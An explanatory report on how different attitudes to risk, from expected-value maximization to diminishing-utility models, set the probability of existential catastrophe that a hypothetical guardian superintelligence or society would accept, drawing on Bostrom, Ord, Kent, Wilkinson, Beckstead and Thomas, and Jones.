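# Risk Aversion and Expected-Value Maximization in Setting an Existential Risk Threshold

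## What an existential risk threshold is

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk threshold is the highest probability of such a catastrophe that a decision-maker accepts, whether in one choice, per year or in total. People set similar thresholds for lesser harms. A patient agrees to an operation that kills one patient in a thousand but might refuse it if it killed one in ten. Regulators set a maximum yearly chance that a nuclear waste store will harm people living nearby.

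An existential risk threshold matters most for an agent with the power to enforce it. Suppose people build an AI far more capable than themselves and give it the task of protecting humanity. It could stop nearly any dangerous activity, but nearly everything that makes lives longer, richer or freer carries some danger. So it has to decide how much danger to allow, and that depends on its attitude to risk, meaning how it weighs a small chance of losing everything against a large chance of gaining a lot. Philosophers and economists have worked out several such attitudes in detail, and given the same facts, these give thresholds ranging from almost zero to well over one half.

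### Catastrophe and probability

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early, stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a dismally flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. Most of these can happen while billions of people are still alive. Deciding whether a future is "flawed" takes a value judgement, as Bostrom grants, so two protectors with the same 1% threshold but different ideas of a good future would forbid different things.

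Bostrom uses "probability" in the definition to mean the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the present evidence. It cannot mean a frequency, because there are no past human extinctions to count. In Bostrom's sense, a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if the cave is empty.

A very strict threshold is hard to enforce because the risk analysis itself may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance that an experiment destroys the world, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their calculation contains a serious mistake. If the danger given such a mistake is one in a thousand, the possible mistake contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times what the physicists calculated. Bostrom makes the general point that for very improbable disasters, most of the risk may lie in the chance that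 the analysis is wrong. Enforcing a threshold of one in a billion therefore requires analyses that fail about that rarely, which is much harder than finding activities that look safe.

### The guardian

A guardian superintelligence is an aligned AI (one that pursues the goals people meant it to have) that is far more capable than people and has the task and the power to protect humanity from existential catastrophe. No such system exists, but earlier work has discussed the role. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off every threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Such a machine could govern without people noticing, enforcing a few background conditions, such as security, and leaving the rest to the inhabitants.

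A singleton is attractive because it can end arms races and other contests that rival powers cannot end by themselves. Bostrom's main worry is that everything then depends on a single power. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it or take in the people who flee, but there would be no outside states to do this if a singleton went bad. Any estimate of total existential risk should therefore include the chance that the singleton itself turns out to be the catastrophe.

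In *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in the forum essay *what is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". A guardian would exist to secure this condition, though Ord assigns the work to norms and institutions. Keeping risk low is more demanding than getting it low.

### The standard gamble

We can compare attitudes to risk using a simple choice. The guardian can either keep a future worth 1 or accept a probability δ of existential catastrophe, worth 0, in exchange for a future worth G > 1 if the catastrophe doesn't happen. For example, if a medical technology would double the value of the future but has a 1% chance of ending humanity, then G is 2 and δ is 0.01.

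The one-off threshold, written δ\*, is the highest δ at which the guardian still accepts. A guardian whose δ\* for a doubled future is 0.005 forbids the technology, while one whose δ\* is 0.3 permits it. Nearly all the disagreement between theories of risk is about how δ\* should depend on G, that is, how much more risk a larger G can justify and whether some level of risk is too high for any G to justify.

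Refusing the gamble is seldom perfectly safe, although the setup so far assumes it is. The baseline risk, b, is the probability of catastrophe if the guardian refuses, so refusing yields the future worth 1 only with probability 1 − b. To be comparable with b, δ must cover every cause of catastrophe after acceptance, including any baseline risk that remains. The gamble then adds a risk of δ − b, which is negative for some gambles. For example, a vaccine programme with a tiny chance of creating a new pathogen may still leave humanity safer than no programme.

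### Why no guardian can do without a threshold

Ord calls zero extinction risk an impossible target and thinks that attempts to reach it may well do harm. No prohibition on Earth could remove all the risk, since, as Bostrom points out, a vacuum collapse triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could end everything at any moment.

A threshold of zero would nonetheless prohibit a great deal. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2002) discussed the fear that a heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in the United States might produce a form of matter that consumed the planet. He argued for extremely strict limits on such risks and considered the objection that, applied consistently, they would halt much of human activity besides colliders. He replied that further work can often reduce the catastrophe risk from a particular mechanism by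 many orders of magnitude, and that a policy that proved impossible to apply would need revision. This is a fair defence of a very low threshold but not of a threshold of zero, because almost any new drug, power source or line of research could conceivably lead to disaster, and more research can make that less probable without ruling it out.

Refusing new technology also carries existential risk. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that nature alone poses an existential risk below one in 870,000 a year. Human inventions such as nuclear weapons add to that risk. If technology froze at a level where the yearly risk is above zero, they argue, humanity would face that risk every year until a catastrophe happened. Going back a century would not help either, since people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. In a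 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that the growing literature on the trade-off between consumption and risk treats stagnation as safe, which it is not if any risky technology already exists.

The size of b depends on how far ahead the guardian looks. If the baseline risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a gamble with a 5% chance of catastrophe would remove that risk for good, refusing is safer over the next century, at roughly 1% against 5%. Over any period longer than about 513 years, accepting is safer, even for a guardian that cares only about survival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a probability of extinction is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions and endpoint are clear.

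Baseline risk can justify a gamble on safety grounds only to the extent that the gamble reduces it. Some people instead hold that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the dangers humanity already faces, which Kent calls the argument of dominant risk. The "asteroid test" is a precise version that permits anything with an extinction risk below about one in a billion a year, roughly the risk from large asteroids. Kent is not persuaded, and compares the argument to that of an industry that kills 10,000 unconsenting people a year and defends itself by saying that far more die of old age. A collider does not deflect asteroids, so its risk adds to b and makes δ larger than b, however small the addition.

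An actor that declines to name a number still accepts some level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one AI developer for promising, in vague and discretionary terms, to keep risk at an "acceptable" level, when the company should state its tolerance because it "nonetheless will operate with one". Similarly, a guardian accepts the risk that follows from whatever it permits or leaves alone.

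### One choice, one year, all time

A threshold may take the form of a cutoff for one choice, an annual ceiling, or a total budget for all time.

One famous cutoff dates from the Second World War, when physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had resolved not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. Kent notes that Compton seems never to have corrected her. In the standard gamble, this cutoff is a δ\* of 0.000003, with an Allied bomb as the prize.

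Kent's own proposal is an annual ceiling. He began from British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect prohibit more than a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people. Killing six billion people, the whole population when he wrote, is roughly a billion times worse, so consistency requires a catastrophe risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and far below 10⁻²² if the lives of future generations count. These limits apply to a single avoidable activity. They could not currently serve as ceilings on total risk, because the risk from asteroids alone is about a million times the looser limit.

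Confusing one form of threshold with another leads to errors. A group of physicists who defended the Brookhaven collider derived an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance that ten years of running would destroy the Earth, and concluded that it was "safe" to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that fifty million ten-year runs at that bound would carry a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. A guardian that uses only a per-project cutoff could make a similar mistake. If it approves a thousand projects a year, each with a one in a million chance of catastrophe, humanity faces a risk of about 0.1% a year, even though no single approval looks reckless.

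An annual ceiling has the same weakness over longer periods. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. The expected time until catastrophe is 10,000 years, and the chance of lasting 100,000 years is about one in 22,000. Ord works through nearly the same case, 1% a century, and notes that the resulting average of 100 centuries is only 5% of the time humanity has already survived. He contrasts it with a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on).

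| Centuries from now | Chance of survival at a constant 1% a century | Chance of survival if the risk falls by a tenth each century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% |

The right-hand column levels off permanently at about 90.46%, as happens when total risk is kept within a budget. Ord wants humanity to set a "strict risk budget" for its entire future and divide it among the generations. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulation, the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e⁻ˣ, where X is the yearly risk summed over all future time, so this probability is above zero only if X is finite. A guardian that will tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe over all time has a budget of X ≈ 0.105. At 1 in 10,000 a year, it uses up that budget in about 1,050 years and may then allow no more risk. To stay within the budget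 indefinitely, it has to keep reducing the annual risk.

Mathematically, a falling risk is not quite enough. If the risk were 1% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, it would approach zero but X would still be infinite. The chance of survival would take about 10³⁰ centuries to drop to one half, though, so this doesn't matter in practice. The forum essay on Ord points out that if the future ends in a trillion years, when the last stars die, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1%. So the risk can level off at some very low level if the future is finite, and must keep falling for ever only if the future lasts for ever.

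The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, doubts that it makes sense for anyone alive to target total risk. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years requires a risk per century of under two in a million, while Ord puts the risk for the present century at about one in six. People now can do something about the risk in nearby centuries but little about the risk a million centuries on. This is a strong objection to human planners targeting total risk. It has less force against a guardian, since Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, and an agent that expects to stay in charge throughout can sensibly target total risk, provided it is right about its own permanence.

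### Beliefs about risk and attitudes to risk

People may disagree about whether to accept a gamble because they differ over probabilities, utilities or attitudes to risk. A probability expresses how likely someone thinks an outcome is. A utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth, either to a particular agent or by some ethical standard, and it need not rise in proportion to money, years of life or population. An attitude to risk shows up in choices between gambles when people agree on the odds and the prizes. For example, if two people are offered £1,000 for certain or a fair coin toss for £2,500, one may take the money and the other the toss, though both agree the coin is fair. Some theorists explain this difference by the shape of the utility function, and others treat attitude to risk as a separate factor.

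Most public argument about existential risk is about probabilities. AI researchers give estimates of "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It warns that some people mean literal extinction and others count lesser disasters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and more than 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, a researcher there. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 language models answered a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers, whose answers had varied widely.

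None of these numbers is a threshold. Suppose one adviser thinks a technology has a 10% chance of ending humanity but would accept 20% because the benefits are so large, while another puts the chance at 2% but would accept no more than 1%. The first adviser would go ahead despite being more pessimistic, and the second would stop. An observer also can't infer someone's threshold from their conduct. A person who expects a 25% chance of disaster and builds AI anyway may be willing to accept a high risk, or may believe that b is even higher because less careful rivals would build it instead.

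Compton's figure of three in a million has drawn both kinds of criticism. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, told Kent through an intermediary that the figure was "far, far too large" as an estimate of the danger, and suspected that Compton had made it up. Better physics can resolve that dispute. Kent also wondered whether people today would accept a real three in a million chance of ending the world for the sake of the bomb, which is not a question physics can answer. A guardian superintelligence would presumably be a far better forecaster than anyone at Los Alamos, so it could greatly reduce the first kind of disagreement, but it would still need a threshold δ\*.

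## Why expected-value maximization accepts large risks

The simplest attitude to risk is to maximize expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A guardian with this attitude ignores how widely the outcomes differ. Such a guardian is indifferent between a sure future worth 1 and an even chance of a future worth 2 or no future.

### The threshold formula

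In the standard gamble with no baseline risk, refusing is worth 1 and accepting has an expected value of (1 − δ)G. The guardian accepts when (1 − δ)G is greater than 1, which gives a one-off threshold of

δ\* = 1 − 1/G.

With a baseline risk b, refusing is worth only 1 − b, and the threshold becomes

δ\* = 1 − (1 − b)/G.

| Value of the future if the gamble succeeds (G) | δ\* with no baseline risk | δ\* with b = 10% | δ\* with b = 50% |
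|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The guardian accepts any gamble that divides the chance of survival by less than G. Doubling the value of the future justifies cutting the chance of survival by up to half, whether from 100% to 50% or from 50% to 25%. A higher baseline risk therefore raises the total risk that the guardian accepts but lowers the risk that the gamble may add, here from 50 percentage points to 25.

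For small gains, the threshold is almost equal to the gain, so making the future 1% better justifies a risk of just under 1%. By this formula, Compton's cutoff of three in a million was right if an Allied bomb would raise the value of the whole future by three parts in a million. This is less permissive than it may seem, because if humanity has a billion good years ahead, three millionths of them is 3,000 years. The gain G can be large only if the gamble improves most of what counts, so the threshold depends heavily on whose lives count.

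### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the same arithmetic to get a cutoff of 97%. His "go/no-go" model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive would have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Superintelligence might improve medicine enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%.

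This is the standard gamble with G = 35. Bostrom's general version also accounts for quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding qualities of life, then launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀). If life after the launch were twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%. If success brought only 20 extra years at today's quality of life, the cutoff would be 33%.

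Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people already alive, which is called the person-affecting view. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist later, for future work. If humanity went extinct, each person alive today would lose about 40 years of life, but they will all die fairly soon anyway. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

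The 97% threshold depends mostly on this premise. Suppose that people now alive account for a thousandth of the value of the future, and that the gamble multiplies their share by 35 without improving anyone else's. Then G is 1.034 and the threshold is 3.3%. If they account for a millionth, the threshold is about 0.003%. The same formula can therefore make an expected-value maximizer reckless or very cautious, depending on how many future people it counts.

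The 97% also depends on the choice being now or never. The same rule, with the same premise about who counts, gives a much lower threshold for a guardian that can wait. Bostrom also models a launch that people can postpone while safety research reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%, however high the risk was to begin with. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, and the deaths from other causes during that year would cancel the gain. The threshold is 32% if the risk falls by 5% a year, and about 3% if it halves every year. Starting from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, during which roughly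 a fifth of the people now alive would die.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole exercise. He complains that Bostrom counts only existing people, which is out of character given how much Bostrom's earlier work drew attention to future generations. He adds that Bostrom considers mostly people's well-being and leaves out what they want. Many people care about what happens after they die, and Häggström expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a lifespan of 1,000 years. He cites no survey for this, but his point about consent doesn't depend on one. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

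Readers who debated the paper with Bostrom online made a different criticism. One of his footnotes allows x to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so a 97% chance that everyone dies is equal in the model to the certain death of 97% of people. One reader argued that nearly everybody would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the 3% who survive in the other case could rebuild.

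Bostrom replied that the 97% is the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and is not meant as an acceptable risk. He noted that the model ignores how the gains are distributed and whether extra years lose value as life gets longer. In his later models, which include diminishing value, launching is still worthwhile at substantial levels of risk. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers were the same. The paper explicitly does not recommend any particular policy.

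This is a fair account of what Bostrom claimed, but it doesn't change the result for a guardian that maximizes the expected life-years of people now alive. Such a guardian weighs nothing else, so in a now-or-never choice it accepts any gamble that raises life expectancy, and its risk threshold is 97%. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to change either what the guardian values or its attitude to risk. Counting future people changes what it values and greatly lowers the threshold in this case, but it doesn't solve the problem when the gamble could multiply the whole future.

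### Double or nothing

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen described such a gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cowen's game has a 51% chance that a second Earth appears elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

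The threshold for a doubled future is 50%, so an expected-value maximizer accepts a 49% risk. If it wins and is offered another doubling, it accepts the same risk again, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the larger future and the current one.

| Rounds played | Value of the future if humanity survives | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
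| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.2 |

After ten rounds, expected value is up 22%, but there is a 99.88% chance that humanity is gone. The guardian has made no arithmetic error. The ten rounds amount to one standard gamble with G = 1,024, for which δ\* is 99.90%, slightly above the 99.88% total risk.

If the game has no last round, expected-value maximization gives no best stopping point, because planning to stop one round later always has a higher expected value. But a guardian that never stops loses everything with probability 1. Cowen suggested this when he asked, "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a game in which the prize doubles with every successful coin toss, so its expected value is infinite even though nearly everyone who plays wins little.

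Bankman-Fried never gave an outright yes, but he agreed "very strongly" that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should be neutral about risk to it. He replied to Cowen's question that the paradox might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He added the caveat that if the two Earths are in the same universe, people might have settled the second one anyway, so duplicating the Earth would not double the value of the future. Many apparent doublings may have the same problem. For example, a technology that brings a good future forward by a century looks like a large gain to people alive today but adds little to the future's total value.

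Two years later, Cowen (2024) recalled the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, after Judge Lewis Kaplan, sentencing Bankman-Fried for fraud, described him as willing to "flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Bankman-Fried's crimes are weak evidence against the rule, since someone can be risk-neutral about total welfare without stealing. People who have no sympathy with him still face the puzzle. One participant in the forum discussion *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* strongly disagrees with his answer but doesn't know what to say once easy objections, such as doubting that the doubling is real, are ruled out. A person who still won't play has to reject some premise behind the rule.

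### From rational preferences to expected value

The best-known argument for the rule starts from a theorem about rational preferences. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered agents whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
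- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise.

They proved that such an agent behaves as if it had a utility function and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility.

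Each axiom has some appeal. An agent that violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original option and less money. Independence seems reasonable because C is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to change one's preference between A and B. Continuity excludes a threshold of zero, because if the guardian prefers a larger future to the present one, it must accept some gamble on it with a small enough chance of catastrophe. Some theorists reject independence. The best developed theory without it is risk-weighted expected utility, which a later section covers.

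However, the theorem leaves most of the question about thresholds open. If catastrophe has a utility of 0 and the present future has a utility of 1, a guardian whose threshold for a doubled future is δ\* must give the doubled future a utility of 1/(1 − δ\*). That utility is 2 for a threshold of 50% and about 1.01 for a threshold of 1%. Both guardians satisfy all four axioms, which only restrict how thresholds for different gambles relate to each other. For example, a guardian that accepts up to a 1% risk for one doubling and another 1% for the next must accept up to 1.99% for a single gamble that quadruples the future, since 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

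Expected-value maximization goes beyond expected-utility maximization by assuming that utility is proportional to value, so a future worth twice as much has twice the utility. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) distinguishes two ways of understanding the rule. In the first, there are independent facts about how much better one outcome is than another, and the rule determines how to gamble given those facts. In the second, "how much better" is ambiguous until we settle how to gamble, and the rule defines it.

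If the rule is a definition, the premise is trivially true, but the rule can't guide the guardian. Calling a future "worth 2" would only mean that the guardian is indifferent between the present future and an even chance of that one, so the guardian would have to know its threshold before it could know G. The rule can guide the guardian only if there are independent facts about value, and then one can ask why utility should be proportional to them.

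One reason, from *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022), is that an extra unit of moral value is by definition an improvement of one unit, whereas the hundredth dollar or apple can reasonably matter less than the first because these goods are only useful for getting other things. If value is the total good in all lives, an additional life adds the same amount however many others there are.

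A cautious guardian could reply that they can be unwilling to gamble with value even if additional value is worth no less. Beckstead and Thomas call this "pure" risk aversion, in which utility flattens out as a function of value itself.

 Showing that value does not diminish is therefore not enough.

Two of Wilkinson's other principles together supply the missing premise. Scale Independence holds that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every outcome in both by the same positive number. Background Independence holds that it also remains so when we add the same amount of value to every outcome in both, such as value from the distant past that no choice can now affect. Among agents who satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, only those whose utility is proportional to value, apart from an added constant, satisfy both principles.

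Background Independence is hard to give up. Suppose the guardian's utility is the square root of total value, and it is offered a gamble that could double the value of the future. If nothing of value happened in the past, its risk threshold is 29%. If the past contained a hundred times as much value as the future would have without the gamble, its threshold is 49.9%. So the guardian would have to study ancient Egypt, and perhaps distant galaxies, before deciding on a new technology. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection, after a similar argument in population ethics. It is a real objection to departing from expected value, though some people will find this implication easier to accept than a 50% chance of extinction.

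Later sections cover two more arguments for the rule, one based on how gambles average out in the long run and the other on John Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's preferences.

### Tiny chances of vast futures

As G grows, 1 − 1/G approaches 100%, so expected-value maximization accepts any risk short of certainty if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson calls this property fanaticism. By his definition, for any probability above zero and any sure amount of value, some finite prize is so large that that chance of getting it is better than the sure amount. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same property recklessness.

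In Wilkinson's main example, a $2,000 donation can pay either for bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or for speculative physics research. The research has a tiny chance of making it possible to run blissful minds forever on an exotic form of matter. It has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition.

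He argues that such intuitions deserve little trust because people reason badly about small probabilities. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million, and many people regard an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than a harmless one. These mistakes weaken the case for ignoring tiny chances of vast gains. But they also suggest that people worry too little about a 1% chance of catastrophe, so they don't support taking larger risks in general.

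Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism is hard to avoid even without expected-value maximization. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to exchange the ticket for one that is worth ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work than the last. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

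The same thing could happen to a guardian that considers one technology after another, each of which multiplies the value of the future by ten and carries a 0.1% risk of extinction. It has three ways to respond:

- It can approve them all, which is reckless.
- It can refuse one at some point, which is timid. It then holds that some future is so good that no improvement, however large, would justify a tiny increase in risk.
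- It can approve each step but deny that the last position is better than the first, which violates transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of gambles is at least one of reckless, timid, or non-transitive. They find both recklessness and timidity implausible, and they are not inclined to give up transitivity.

Timidity has odd results even when the prize is unlikely from the start, although it looks like the obvious choice for a guardian. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing it so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but saves only 999 in 1% of wins, seems clearly better. The next change raises the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the smaller prize to 998, and later changes continue the pattern. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Each change looked like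 a clear improvement, yet a timid theory implies that in some case like this one the final raffle is no better than the original.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism, and it applies directly to a guardian with a fixed cap on risk. If the guardian never accepts more than a 10% risk of catastrophe, it prefers a trivial gain at a 10% risk to an astronomical gain at a 10.0001% risk. Wilkinson thinks such sensitivity to tiny differences in probability is absurd, especially since nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely. The guardian can avoid it by letting its cap vary with the stakes, but then it violates Scale Independence and may accept one gamble but reject another with the same odds and the same ratio between prizes.

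A defender of caps could say that any rule with a cutoff, such as a speed limit, treats nearly identical cases differently, and that this drawback is worth accepting. That seems reasonable for a rule of thumb, but it is less convincing for an account of which gambles are better, which is Wilkinson's subject.

Recklessness has serious problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that they rank any chance of an infinitely good outcome above every finite certainty. A reckless guardian would choose whatever gave the best chance of an infinitely good future, however small that chance was, and ordinary gains and losses would hardly matter. It might still avoid some gambles, because if survival kept more routes to such a future open, it would refuse risks that the formula permits for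 finite gains. Its conduct would therefore depend on its most speculative beliefs. When Cowen pressed Bankman-Fried on the limits of his view, infinity was the one area where Bankman-Fried doubted that he had the right framework.

Being unsure which theory is right does not keep the guardian from accepting large risks either. Suppose it gives expected value a 1% chance of being the correct theory and a more cautious theory 99%, and maximizes expected utility across the two. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent who handles uncertainty about value this way, and has any credence in a reckless theory, must itself be reckless. Because the stakes under the reckless theory can grow without limit, a large enough prize will always outweigh the guardian's doubts about it.

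## Risk aversion as diminishing value

An expected-value maximizer takes double-or-nothing bets because it assigns exactly twice the utility to a future worth twice as much. Economists who study choices about money usually assume instead that utility rises more slowly than wealth, since an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. An agent with such a utility function still satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but turns down many gambles with a higher expected value than the safe option.

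The curvature, γ, measures how fast extra units lose value. When someone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services in a year) doubles, the value of one more dollar to them falls by a factor of 2 if γ is 1, 4 if γ is 2, and 8 if γ is 3. Suppose a person who consumes $40,000 a year can take a gamble with an even chance of $80,000 or $20,000. To someone with γ = 0, the gamble is worth its average, $50,000. To someone with γ = 1 it is worth $40,000, so they don't mind whether they take it. To someone with γ = 2 it is worth only $32,000, so they turn it down.

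Economists call this family of functions constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, because a person's attitude to gambling a given percentage of their consumption stays the same as they get richer. If c is consumption, the function is c¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ), or log c when γ = 1.

### Utility with a ceiling

If γ is 1 or less, utility grows without limit as consumption grows. If γ is greater than 1, utility is negative and rises toward a ceiling of zero. With γ = 2, for example, utility is −1/c. Going from 1 unit of consumption to 10 raises it by 0.9, and going from 10 to infinity raises it by only another 0.1.

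Bounded utility, which has a fixed ceiling, limits the threshold. If catastrophe has a utility of 0, the guardian never accepts a risk greater than 1 − u/ū, where u is the utility of refusing the gamble and ū is the ceiling. The ceiling therefore makes the guardian cautious only if u is already close to ū. If refusing gives 90% of the highest possible utility, no prize justifies a risk above 10%, but if refusing gives only 5%, the guardian may accept risks of up to 95%.

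The limit also depends on where death sits on the scale. Since −1/c falls to minus infinity as c approaches zero, treating death as zero consumption would make any chance of it unacceptable. The guardian's threshold would be zero, which violates the continuity axiom. Economists who compare wealth with survival therefore set the utility of death at 0 and add a constant to the utility of being alive:

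u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ).

For γ above 1, the constant ū is the ceiling.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

The economist Charles Jones applied this function to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), where he asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He wanted to show which assumptions matter, and he describes some of his inputs as "completely made up".

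In his simple model, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly probability δ of killing everyone. (Elsewhere in this report, δ is the total risk.) All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, it consumes the resulting amount, c, forever. Society chooses only T, the number of years' worth of AI to use. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), and society maximizes that chance multiplied by u(c).

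One more year of AI brings extra consumption but also a probability δ of losing every life. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. If g is the growth rate, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is no more than g. Society should therefore stop at the level of consumption c\* where

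v(c\*) = g/δ.

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10. Society runs the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six. The curvature of the utility function determines how soon that happens.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c), with today's consumption set to 1 | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI | Total risk accepted |
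|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the logarithm of consumption must rise by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, 7c − 1 = 10, so c is 11/7. Jones compares the 55-fold gain with the roughly 18-fold rise in American GDP per person since 1870. Under log utility, the 55-fold gain is worth a one in three chance of human extinction.

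If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, then g/δ is 5, which is less than the v of 6. A year of life is already too valuable to risk, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ in the table. This result depends on the estimate of v, because the break-even yearly risk is 10%/v, or about 1.7% when v is 6. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts consumption per person at $56,000, which would make v about 4.5. Society with log utility would then run the AI for about five years even at a 2% yearly risk, and accept a total risk of about 10%.

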